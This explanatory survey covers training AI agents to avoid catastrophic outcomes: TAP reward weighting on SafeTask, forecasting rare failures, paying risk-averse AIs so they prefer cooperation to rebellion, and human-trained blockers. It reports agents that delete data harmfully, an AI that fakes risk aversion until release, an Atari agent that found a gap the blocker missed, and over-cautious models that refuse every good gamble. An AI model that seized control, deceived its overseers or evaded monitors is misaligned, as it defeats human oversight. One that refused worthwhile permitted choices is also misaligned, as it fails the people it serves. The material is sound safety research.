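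The SafeTask benchmark has 1,295 simulated office jobs in 64 fields of business. In one job, a company asks an agent to delete three old pricing tables. In one out of ten episodes, the tables contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The agent can delete everything with a single command, or first check what depends on the tables and copy the prices.

The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a score z. TAP then turns these scores into weights:

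w = exp(βz) / (sum of exp(βz) over the group), with β = −2
advantage = 1 − (group size × w)

These weights come from the entropic risk objective, which is based on an exponential utility curve. Unlike CVaR, which has a cut-off, this objective gives every attempt some weight, and that weight grows quickly as the reward falls.

Consider a group of ten attempts. Eight act directly and succeed, one checks first, and one acts directly and causes harm.

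| Attempt | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, succeeds (8) | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.99 |
| Checks first (1) | 0.7 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Acts directly, causes harm (1) | −0.5 | −2.94 | −8.85 |

The advantages of the nine direct attempts sum to +0.27 under GRPO and −0.95 under TAP, so GRPO pushes the agent towards acting directly and TAP pushes it towards checking.

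A larger penalty for harm does not solve this under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the increase. In a group of 32, the advantage of a single harmful attempt cannot fall below about −5.6, however large the penalty. The penalty does not affect groups without harm, and training on them still discourages checking. Without this scaling, a large enough penalty would make checking better on average, just as it made Route A better than Route B.

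Dong and colleagues trained three open models and compared TAP with an instruction to be careful, GRPO, and a version of GRPO with a limit on average harm. In the table, harm is the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused damage, and completion is the percentage of safe episodes in which it finished the job. CAPE-Bench, a second benchmark, covers unauthorised actions.

| Model and benchmark | Harm, before | Harm, careful prompt | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
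|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9 | 70.5 | 99.0 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 35.5 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 37.6 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6 | 51.4 | 98.6 | 25.4 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

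TAP caused less harm than GRPO in every case. The limit on average harm did little on SafeTask, where harm stayed above 96 percent for all three models. On a set of customer-service tasks, TAP cut Qwen3-8B's harm from 51.2 to 3.1 percent and raised completion from 16.3 to 20.0 percent, while GRPO made both slightly worse.

TAP training improves results on SafeTask, but the models are still far from safe. Hazards occur in about 12 percent of SafeTask episodes, so Qwen3-8B still causes harm in roughly one episode in twelve after training. OLMo-3-7B gained only three points, in a single training run. The careful prompt did slightly better, although the paper's text ranks TAP above it.

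The loss of usefulness was mostly small. Completion stayed within about five points of GRPO except for OLMo-3-7B on CAPE-Bench, where it was ten points lower. Scores for following instructions hardly changed. But Gemma-3-4B became worse at recognising when no available tool fits a request, with its accuracy falling from 51 to 38 percent on one test and from 57 to 42 percent on another.

The benchmark's design also explains why GRPO did so badly. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask job only if acting directly earned more on average and checking was much better in the worst quarter of outcomes. For most models, every request also included an instruction to make as few tool calls as possible. The results show what happens when one action is better on average and another is better in the worst outcomes, but not how often that happens in real work. When the same action is best by both measures,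 TAP may not reduce the average reward. In a simulation of maize planting where one date was best on both counts, TAP and GRPO both found it.

Scaling the rewards within each group keeps TAP's caution from fading as the attempts become more alike. Without this step, Gemma-3-4B caused harm in 99.6 percent of hazardous episodes. But scaling also removes most of the effect of how large the stakes are. If every reward in a group were a hundred times smaller, the update would be almost the same. Dong and colleagues describe β as the user's own aversion to risk, but few users would want an agent to be as cautious when it might lose a penny as when it might lose a database.

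### Making the worst cases forecastable

A developer may test a model on a million prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Even if the worst test results are good, the model may produce worse ones after release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes how to train models so that test results accurately forecast the worst case.

They build on Jones and colleagues' 2025 forecasting method, which gives each test prompt a risk score for how close the model came to failing, such as the transformed probability of a forbidden answer. The highest scores often lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If one prompt in 10 scores above 2 and one in 100 scores above 3, extending the line gives a forecast that one in 10,000 will score above 5.

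The forecast fails when a rare kind of prompt behaves differently from the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated every model's highest probability of starting a reply with an offensive word.

The training procedure repeatedly splits many prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. The training loss is the squared error in forecasting the highest scores in the large set from the small one. A model could also become predictable by failing more often. In one experiment without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only the parts of the update that would lower a risk score.

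In the main language-model test, Qwen3-0.6B has to keep a password secret. About 0.3 percent of prompts are strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contains none, while the larger set of 891 usually contains at least one. Training used 33 passwords, and the results come from 7 others. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which made the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training directly for low risk, correcting the forecast afterwards, or doing both reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6. The new method lowered the highest risk of a leak about as much as direct training did.

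The second test used a grid where about 0.15 percent of layouts contain many traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the agent trained for higher return. Adding a correction to the forecast raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. The agent's average return rose by 27 percent, and its worst result also improved.

A version meant to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In earlier attempts on these prompts, both the main method and direct training had ruined the model's replies because the penalty for drift applied to the wrong part of the output.

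Developers can use forecasts to identify models that are too risky to release even when no test prompt has caused a failure, whereas TAP and CVaR training are meant to make failures less frequent or less severe.

### Failures that training misses

None of these methods can learn directly from a failure that never occurs in training, which is why CVaR did not protect the driving agents whose records contained no crashes. TAP's training on SafeTask used about 20,000 episodes per model, and a failure that occurs once in a million episodes has only about a 2 percent chance of appearing in that many.

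Engineers can make known hazards occur more often during training. CeSoR does this, and Dong and colleagues made hazards four times as common when training on CAPE-Bench, then adjusted the weights to compensate. However, someone has to know about a hazard before adding it.

Habits learned in training may still carry over to new hazards. An agent that has learned to check before deleting anything could avoid a hazard it has never met, if the check would reveal it. The SafeTask results give some support for this, since the test jobs were new. But those jobs used the same ten types of hazard as the training jobs, so it remains unclear whether checking extends to new types. Leaving several types out of training and then testing the agent on them would help answer this.

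Forecastability training has the same limit. Its small test sets usually lacked the strong attacks, but its large training sets contained them. Schwarzer and Niekum accept that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster given only common prompts can predict the rare scores. Their training changes the model so that the two sets of scores are related, which requires including rare prompts in the training data.

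Errors in the reward model cause a different problem. If the model gives a harmful answer a good score, the answer never enters the tail, and training may make it more common. If the model gives a harmless answer a terrible score, tail training magnifies the mistake, because selecting the lowest scores also tends to select answers the model has scored far too low. Suppose 100 answers all deserve a score of 0 and one receives −10 by error. The average falls by 0.1, but the average of the worst five falls by 2.

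SafeTask avoids much of this by using fixed rules to calculate rewards from the state of a simulated system. Such rules can detect a deleted table, but it is much harder to write rules that judge medical advice. Even rules need checking, and Dong and colleagues had to correct five labels in CAPE-Bench's official checker.

A separate audit can catch some of these errors. Schwarzer and Niekum's risk score covered only the first piece of text in a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none. A program can easily find a leaked password. For harms that are harder to recognise, Liu and colleagues suggest that people score several answers to each prompt, so that the worst share reflects human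 judgement instead of the reward model's scores.

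## Making AI agents risk-averse about their own resources

Penalties, cost limits and training on the worst outcomes all depend on someone recognising harm and scoring it. An AI with goals its developers did not intend might behave well while they are scoring it and pursue its own goals later. As a safeguard, *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI systems to place less and less value on each extra unit of money or computing power. An AI with the wrong goals would then prefer a small, likely payment to a risky attempt to escape human control.

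An AI trained under this proposal avoids gambling with its own income, whereas a driving agent with a fear signal avoids crashes. The AI's caution protects people only when it also leads the AI to choose actions that are safer for them. It gives the AI no reason to avoid an action that endangers people but not its income.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it began making them openly, its developers would retrain it or shut it down. Its only chance of making many paperclips is to rebel, and it loses little if the rebellion fails. They suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. An AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its future pay.

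A risk-neutral AI that believed it had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of the universe's resources, even if it were certain of receiving them. If it saw just a 51 percent chance that people would keep their promise, they would have to offer more than 98 percent. An AI is unlikely to believe such an offer, and one that received so much could soon seize the rest.

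### CARA utility and certainty equivalents

Thornley and MacAskill recommend a utility curve with constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. The first $100 raises utility from 0 to 0.63 and the second raises it to 0.86, but no amount of money can raise it above 1.

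The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent values equally. For a CARA agent and a gamble with uncertain payoff X, it is

CE = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) work through a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If X is the payout in dollars, the average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, which gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The agent would therefore choose the flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. A risk-neutral agent would value the flip at $50.

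If the returns on the two routes from earlier were the agent's own money, in dollars, Route B would have a certainty equivalent of about −$83, compared with $10 for Route A. The −$83 is close to Route B's 5 percent CVaR of −84 only by coincidence.

A CARA agent makes the same choices however rich it is. Extra wealth multiplies every e^(−αX) by the same factor, which cancels when the agent compares two options. An AI with a million dollars would still value the coin flip at $38. Trainers can therefore identify the right choice without knowing how much the AI owns or expects to earn. Because utility has a ceiling, an AI also can't be tempted into a long shot just by a larger prize.

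### Where the $394 comes from

Suppose the AI sees a 50 percent chance that a rebellion would succeed and bring it almost unlimited wealth, and a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. It sees a 51 percent chance that people will pay the promised sum x if it cooperates. With α at 0.01, the calculation is as follows:

1. Rebellion has an average utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
2. Cooperation has an average utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
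3. The AI prefers cooperation if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1 − 0.5/0.51, which is 1/51.
4. That requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The offer can be this small because the AI gets nearly all its utility from the first few hundred dollars. For the same reason, a 50 percent chance of owning the universe has a certainty equivalent of only $69.

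In general, if p is the AI's probability of getting paid and q its probability of a successful rebellion, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[p / (p − q)]

When q is 50 percent, the price falls to about $81 if p is 90 percent and rises to about $622 if p is 50.1 percent. If p is no higher than q, no payment is large enough, so trust matters much more than the amount offered.

An AI has some reason to distrust offers of payment, because developers control almost everything it sees, and both developers and users may make fake offers to test it. Thornley and MacAskill recommend building a record of real payments, making public commitments, and perhaps setting up charitable trusts with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Small payments are easier to trust, because an AI can see that people could easily afford them.

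Payment could also encourage honest work. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe in return for the solution, while the risk-averse AI in their example would accept $1.99.

### How much risk aversion is too much

An AI with a very high α is unlikely to attempt a takeover but may steal small sums. Because it values a few dollars almost as much as a fortune, it chooses whichever option is most likely to pay something. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, it would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394 honestly.

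| α per dollar | Utility of honest work | Utility of theft | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | Honest work |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 | Theft |

The switch comes at an α of about 0.07. A much lower α still allows a deal, but at a higher price. With α at 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about sums around $1,000, and its cooperation costs about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill argue that the work of a very capable AI would be worth more than that. Trainers therefore have a wide range of acceptable values of α to aim for.

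### Training with real payments

Thornley and MacAskill suggest several ways to train AI agents to be risk-averse about their own resources. One is to have the AI choose between options with real payouts, such as a sure $4 or a 50 percent chance of $10, reward it for choosing the one with the higher expected utility on the target utility curve, and let it spend its winnings. They would vary the prizes, probabilities and setting as much as possible.

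Their more ambitious idea is to pay the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning. Without discounting, the payment for a reward r is

payment = (1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − βr × e^(αA))]

where A is what the AI already has and β sets the scale of the payments. If α is 0.01, β is 0.1 and the AI starts with nothing, three successive rewards of 1 earn it $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35. The payments grow because each extra dollar is worth less to the AI, and each of the three raises its utility by exactly 0.1. Training for the highest average reward is then also training for the highest average CARA utility. This does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the AI remains risk-neutral about reward and is risk-averse only about dollars.

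The method can't train risk aversion on tasks that can only succeed or fail, since every agent prefers a higher chance of the larger payment. For such tasks, Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success. They would pay the AI in money rather than in points that people control, because an AI could be cautious about points but still willing to gamble for real resources to get something else it cares about, such as paperclips.

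### From small gambles to astronomical ones

Developers can't safely or cheaply offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using hypothetical choices, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using α = 0.01 to define the right answer. They then tested it on far larger prizes, where a "cooperate" option gave a good chance of a moderate sum and a "rebel" option gave a lower chance of a vast one.

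The study compared three main training methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate worked answers. Tie training did the same but included questions in which two or three options were equally good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to favour the risk-averse answer in each pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. The untrained model cooperated in 2.45 percent of these astronomical cases. The rate rose to about 65 percent with supervised fine-tuning, 67 percent with tie training and 46 percent with DPO. In another set of their results, averaged over five random seeds, the rates were about 70, 70 and 52 percent. They saw similar effects in four other models, with little loss of general ability.

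These are large improvements, but a model that still chooses to rebel in about a third of cases is a poor safeguard. If an AI cooperated 67 percent of the time and had ten independent opportunities to rebel, it would have only about a 2 percent chance of cooperating every time.

Generalizing from the training gambles to the test gambles may also be easier than it looks. With α at 0.01, $1,000 already gives 99.995 percent of the highest possible utility, so a model that calculates utility correctly treats $10,000 and an astronomical prize as nearly equal. The worked answers in training included such calculations, so the model may have learned a procedure for answering questions about gambles without becoming more cautious in general.

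### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a general disposition instead. They wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula. Training then worked in three steps:

1. The model answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, without seeing the constitution.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, estimated how likely it would have been to write each piece of the answer.
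3. The training system adjusted the first model to make its answers more like those the copy would give.

They repeated this for 500 steps, with 128 answers per step. The 960 training questions covered subjects from personal finance to farming, and none included the lettered gambles from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of the constitution and tried each on four models. The table shows how often the models chose the cooperative option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

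| Model | Untrained | Best character training | Constitution in the prompt | Best of Zhang and colleagues' methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned to behave that way without it. The comparison slightly favours character training, because its figure is the best of twelve attempts and the last column is the best of three. The constitution's wording had a large effect, with cooperation rates on Gemma-4-31B ranging from 45 to 91 percent across the twelve versions. Statements about what the model is like were more effective than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results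 worse.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the questions. They hid the choice inside a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced the numerical probabilities with words, or asked it to divide a budget. Across these four tests, the best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, while models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. Both Qwen models trained on worked answers put the whole budget into the gamble on nearly every budget question, which supports the suspicion that these models had learned a procedure tied to the original question format. On the Gemma models, however, the best of Zhang and colleagues' methods did better than character training.

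A fifth test offered gambles that an agent with α at 0.01 should accept and a more timid one should refuse. It revealed severe over-caution in Gemma-4-31B, the model with the highest cooperation rate:

| Model | Accepts good gambles, untrained | Accepts good gambles, trained | Myopic choices, untrained | Myopic choices, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 97% | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 98% | 33% | 72% |
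| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 59% | 25% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 0% | 7% | 26% |

The gamble columns use the best character-trained version of each model, and the final column averages all twelve. The trained Gemma-4-31B refused all 64 good gambles and put nothing into the risky option in a typical budget question. It usually answered in a couple of words, without any calculation. The untrained model accepted every good gamble when it had the same constitution in its prompt, so the constitution's wording did not cause the refusals. Training seems to have turned a graded attitude to risk into a habit of choosing whatever looked safest. This model also ranked best of the four on cooperation, so a developer who measured only cooperation would have missed the problem.

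The last two columns show how often the models preferred a quick reward to a better one later. This tendency rose in all four models, although nobody intended to train it. Some of the rise may come from the training method. A constitution about the curator of a small mineral museum, which did not mention risk, raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 33 to 53 percent, but it did not raise Gemma-4-31B's rate.

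Short-sightedness could make some deals more expensive. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that people cannot yet evaluate. In their example, an AI that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would need about $633 in five years instead of $394 now. At 50 percent, it would need almost $3,000. But a short-sighted AI might also be less interested in a takeover whose benefits took years to arrive.

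### How risk-averse current models are

Few current models have the attitude that Thornley and MacAskill want. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues asked models to choose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. From the point where each model switched to the sure amount, they estimated its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble. The estimate rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model with no risk aversion would take it over 9 sure tokens but could still choose 10 sure tokens, which would put its estimate at about 9.5. GPT-5.6's result is therefore consistent with no risk aversion.

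A CARA agent would also produce this at such low stakes. If the tokens were dollars and α were 0.01, the certainty equivalent would be $9.50. The CARA agent differs noticeably from a risk-neutral one only with larger sums. A 50 percent chance of $2,000 is worth $1,000 to the risk-neutral agent and $69 to the CARA agent. Testing whether a model has the intended attitude therefore requires stakes of very different sizes.

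Mikaelson and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs, who would receive them, and whether they were money, computer chips or something else. Newer models were more consistent across these changes and closer to risk-neutral. Many of them seem to just calculate the average payoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers depended surprisingly little on details such as legal constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context. Its answers also varied more when the researchers repeated or reworded a question, although the paper's text describes it as the more stable model. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

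Larger prizes made three of the four untrained models in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments less cautious, which is the opposite of what the proposal needs. Gemma-4-31B chose the cooperative option in 25 percent of medium-stakes cases, 14 percent of high-stakes cases and 2.5 percent of astronomical-stakes cases. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.8-27B followed the same pattern, while Qwen3.5-9B changed little.

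Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent decrease in its appetite for risk. They warn that this can discourage worthwhile risks, such as good investments. Unlike the caution produced by the targeted training that Thornley and MacAskill propose, this caution is a side effect and isn't limited to the AI's own resources.

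All of these tests use questions about gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers may not predict what it does as an agent. Their gambles also all had even odds, while the cases that matter most for safety often involve a very small chance of an extreme outcome.

### Objections and replies

A risk-averse AI would still rebel if it were almost certain of success. Suppose it thinks a takeover has a 99 percent chance of succeeding and that people are 95 percent likely to keep a promise to pay it. The takeover then has a certainty equivalent of $461, while the promised payment, however large, has a certainty equivalent of at most $300. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit, but reply that weaker AIs will come first and that even a powerful AI may wonder whether an apparent opportunity is a test. People could pay the weaker AIs to reveal their true goals and help make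 later systems safe. The proposal could therefore give people more time, but its value depends on how much useful safety work the weaker AIs do.

Another worry is that a cautious AI would refuse useful orders that carry a tiny risk of catastrophe. CARA utility has an upper limit, but it falls without limit as losses grow. With α at 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would turn down a nearly certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. If it were risk-averse about human welfare in the same way, it might refuse an order that would almost certainly do great good.

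Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment would reduce this problem, because the AI could spend the money to soften a catastrophe. For a CARA agent, an extra $394 cuts the disutility of a loss of any size by a factor of 51. The AI therefore cares mainly about catastrophes in which it does not get paid. If it is 50 percent sure of receiving and using its pay in a catastrophe, it will accept orders that double the overall risk of catastrophe. It will accept a tenfold increase if it is 90 percent sure, and a thousandfold increase if it is 99.9 percent sure.

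They use the same argument against the worry that an AI would seize power to prevent a catastrophe. In their example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the AI rebels and 20 percent if it cooperates. If the AI cooperates and has a 51 percent chance of being paid, the chance of a catastrophe without pay is 9.8 percent. This is slightly less than the 10 percent chance if it rebels, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

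This reply relies heavily on the exact shape of the curve. For an AI that only roughly follows CARA, $394 may not remove 98 percent of the harm of an enormous disaster, and Thornley and MacAskill expect training to achieve only a rough approximation. A real catastrophe could also prevent people from paying, or make money useless. Thornley and MacAskill concede that the problem is not fully solved, especially where the original risk is very low and an order would multiply it many times.

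Risk aversion can also conflict with good motives. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may rightly fund ten projects hoping that one succeeds. If an AI shared that aim and each dollar did the same amount of good, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would make it prefer a sure $70 for charity to a 50 percent chance of $1 billion. Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that tries to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of a worse fate. They advise companies against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. They would instead combine it with following instructions within firm rules, so that the AI would treat serious disobedience as a catastrophe.

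A more capable AI might also reject the preference on reflection, since it seems foolish to choose a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the choice looks unwise but argue that it is consistent. CARA agents obey the standard axioms of rational choice, so they won't accept a series of trades that leaves them with a certain loss.

Repeating a gamble doesn't change a CARA agent's choice either, because its certainty equivalents for independent gambles add up. A CARA agent that prefers $40 to the coin flip for $100 also prefers $4,000 to a hundred flips, even though the flips would bring in more than $4,000 about 97 percent of the time. Some other risk-averse agents would accept a long series of such flips while refusing each one alone.

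Consistency removes one reason to abandon the preference, but it does not show that training will create that preference. An AI that already has ambitious goals could pretend to be risk-averse until its developers release it. Thornley and MacAskill hope to train risk aversion before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend. They cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This suggests the behaviour can be taught quickly, but the experiment did not test whether it would persist when the model had a real opportunity to gain power.

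### Matching the user's attitude to risk

An AI that manages someone else's money should not simply apply its own caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues argued in 2024 that an agent's attitude to risk should suit its user's goals. Mikaelson and colleagues adopt the same view, on which an agent is misaligned if it is too bold or too cautious on the user's behalf. For example, a retired person living on savings and an investor who funds new companies could reasonably want the same AI to make different choices.

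An AI can be risk-averse about its own resources and nearly risk-neutral about the user's. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose contract rewards taking larger risks with the fund's money. Suppose a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 receives 1 percent of the user's profits. Its effective α for the user's money is 0.0001, so it values a coin flip that pays the user $100 or nothing at $49.88, close to the average payout of $50. It would value the same flip for its own money at $38.

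Under Dhoot and colleagues' constitution, the model should follow the user's risk preferences when it handles the user's resources. The best Gemma-4-31B version largely limited its risk aversion to its own resources. It made the CARA choice in 81 percent of cases about its own computing time but in only 26 percent of cases about a user's money, compared with 21 percent before training. Tie training, which had no such instruction, raised the rate for a user's money to 81 percent. Gemma-4-12B distinguished less between its own resources and the user's. Its best version made the CARA choice in 57 percent of cases about a user's money, up from 23 percent before training.

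The benchmark scores the cautious choice as correct even when the money belongs to a user, so a higher score can mean worse alignment with a user who wants the highest average return. A better test would state each user's preference and check whether the model follows it. But Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the more an agent's attitude to risk varies with the situation, the less its behaviour in tests reveals about what it will do in a new one.

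## A person who blocks dangerous actions during training

An agent can't learn from its own disasters without first having some, but a person who watches it train can step in before one happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran the founding experiment on this idea in *Trial without Error*. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a video game without a single catastrophe, and how many hours of human work that would take.

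### From overseer to blocker

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The overseer never has to write this definition down, because every decision to block or allow an action is an example of it. Training has three stages:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
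2. A neural network called the blocker trains on the recorded decisions. It takes in the screen image and the proposed action, and predicts whether the person would have blocked it.
3. The blocker takes over from the person, the game returns to full speed, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours.

The human stage lasted about four and a half hours, and two of the researchers acted as overseers. Letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a harmless action, so the blocker's threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn the game. The blocker does a similar job to the fear classifier in intrinsic fear, but it learns from a person's decisions instead of the agent's own catastrophes.

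### Results in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose outcomes in Atari games to stand in for catastrophes, since losing a life in a game does no real harm. The player could avert each outcome at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise danger but did not need to play well.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" |
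| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own barriers | The same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Another choice by the agent |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in every game. When a person and then a blocker oversaw it, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

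Another set of agents received penalties for catastrophes but was never blocked from acting. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the most an agent could gain in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the algorithm cut every reward to 1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might collect. The penalized agents did much better than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rates did not appear to be falling to zero in any game. The charts by Saunders and colleagues show totals of a few dozen catastrophes in Pong, roughly ten thousand in Road Runner and more than a hundred thousand in Space Invaders.

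To investigate the remaining catastrophes in Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the agent still attempted one with the blocker in place. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it picked actions at random according to its own probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Attempts per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
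| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the attempts, but always taking the most probable action did not, so randomness was not the cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. This is the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described, and it occurred in an agent trained with a very large penalty.

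### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can exploit a loophole by dying at the right moment, which lets it repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker probably failed to detect the danger because that position looks different from the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

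The penalty did not protect against the blocker's mistakes. Once the person had left, the blocker determined both which actions were stopped and which were penalised, so a death that it missed carried no penalty and led to extra points. Ordinary reward learning then turned an occasional mistake into a habit. The agent could learn this without knowing that a blocker existed, because it tried many variations and repeated those that earned points.

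Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which the blocker had trained, then trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They knew the blocker needed this repair only because the agent had already died many times.

Testing the blocker beforehand may not reveal such a gap. A blocker that catches all 120 test catastrophes could still miss up to 2.5 percent of similar ones, at the 95 percent confidence level. The miss rate can be much higher during training, because the agent repeats the missed actions that earn points.

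### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Few examples were needed because the catastrophe was simple, and they came quickly because an untrained agent kept trying it. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, labelling would have taken about 110 days of continuous work. The table adds two invented cases with more varied catastrophes.

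| Case | ρ | N | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the danger | 100,000 | 120 | 2,667 hours |
| Ten equally common kinds of catastrophe, 120 examples of each | 166 | 1,200 | 44 hours |
| One kind that makes up 1 percent of catastrophes | 16,600 | 120 | 443 hours |

Handling many kinds of catastrophe is therefore manageable as long as every kind is common. The rarest kind that the blocker has to recognise determines how much time is needed. On Route B, where one trip in a hundred ends in disaster, collecting 120 examples would take about 12,000 trips. At half an hour each, that is 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

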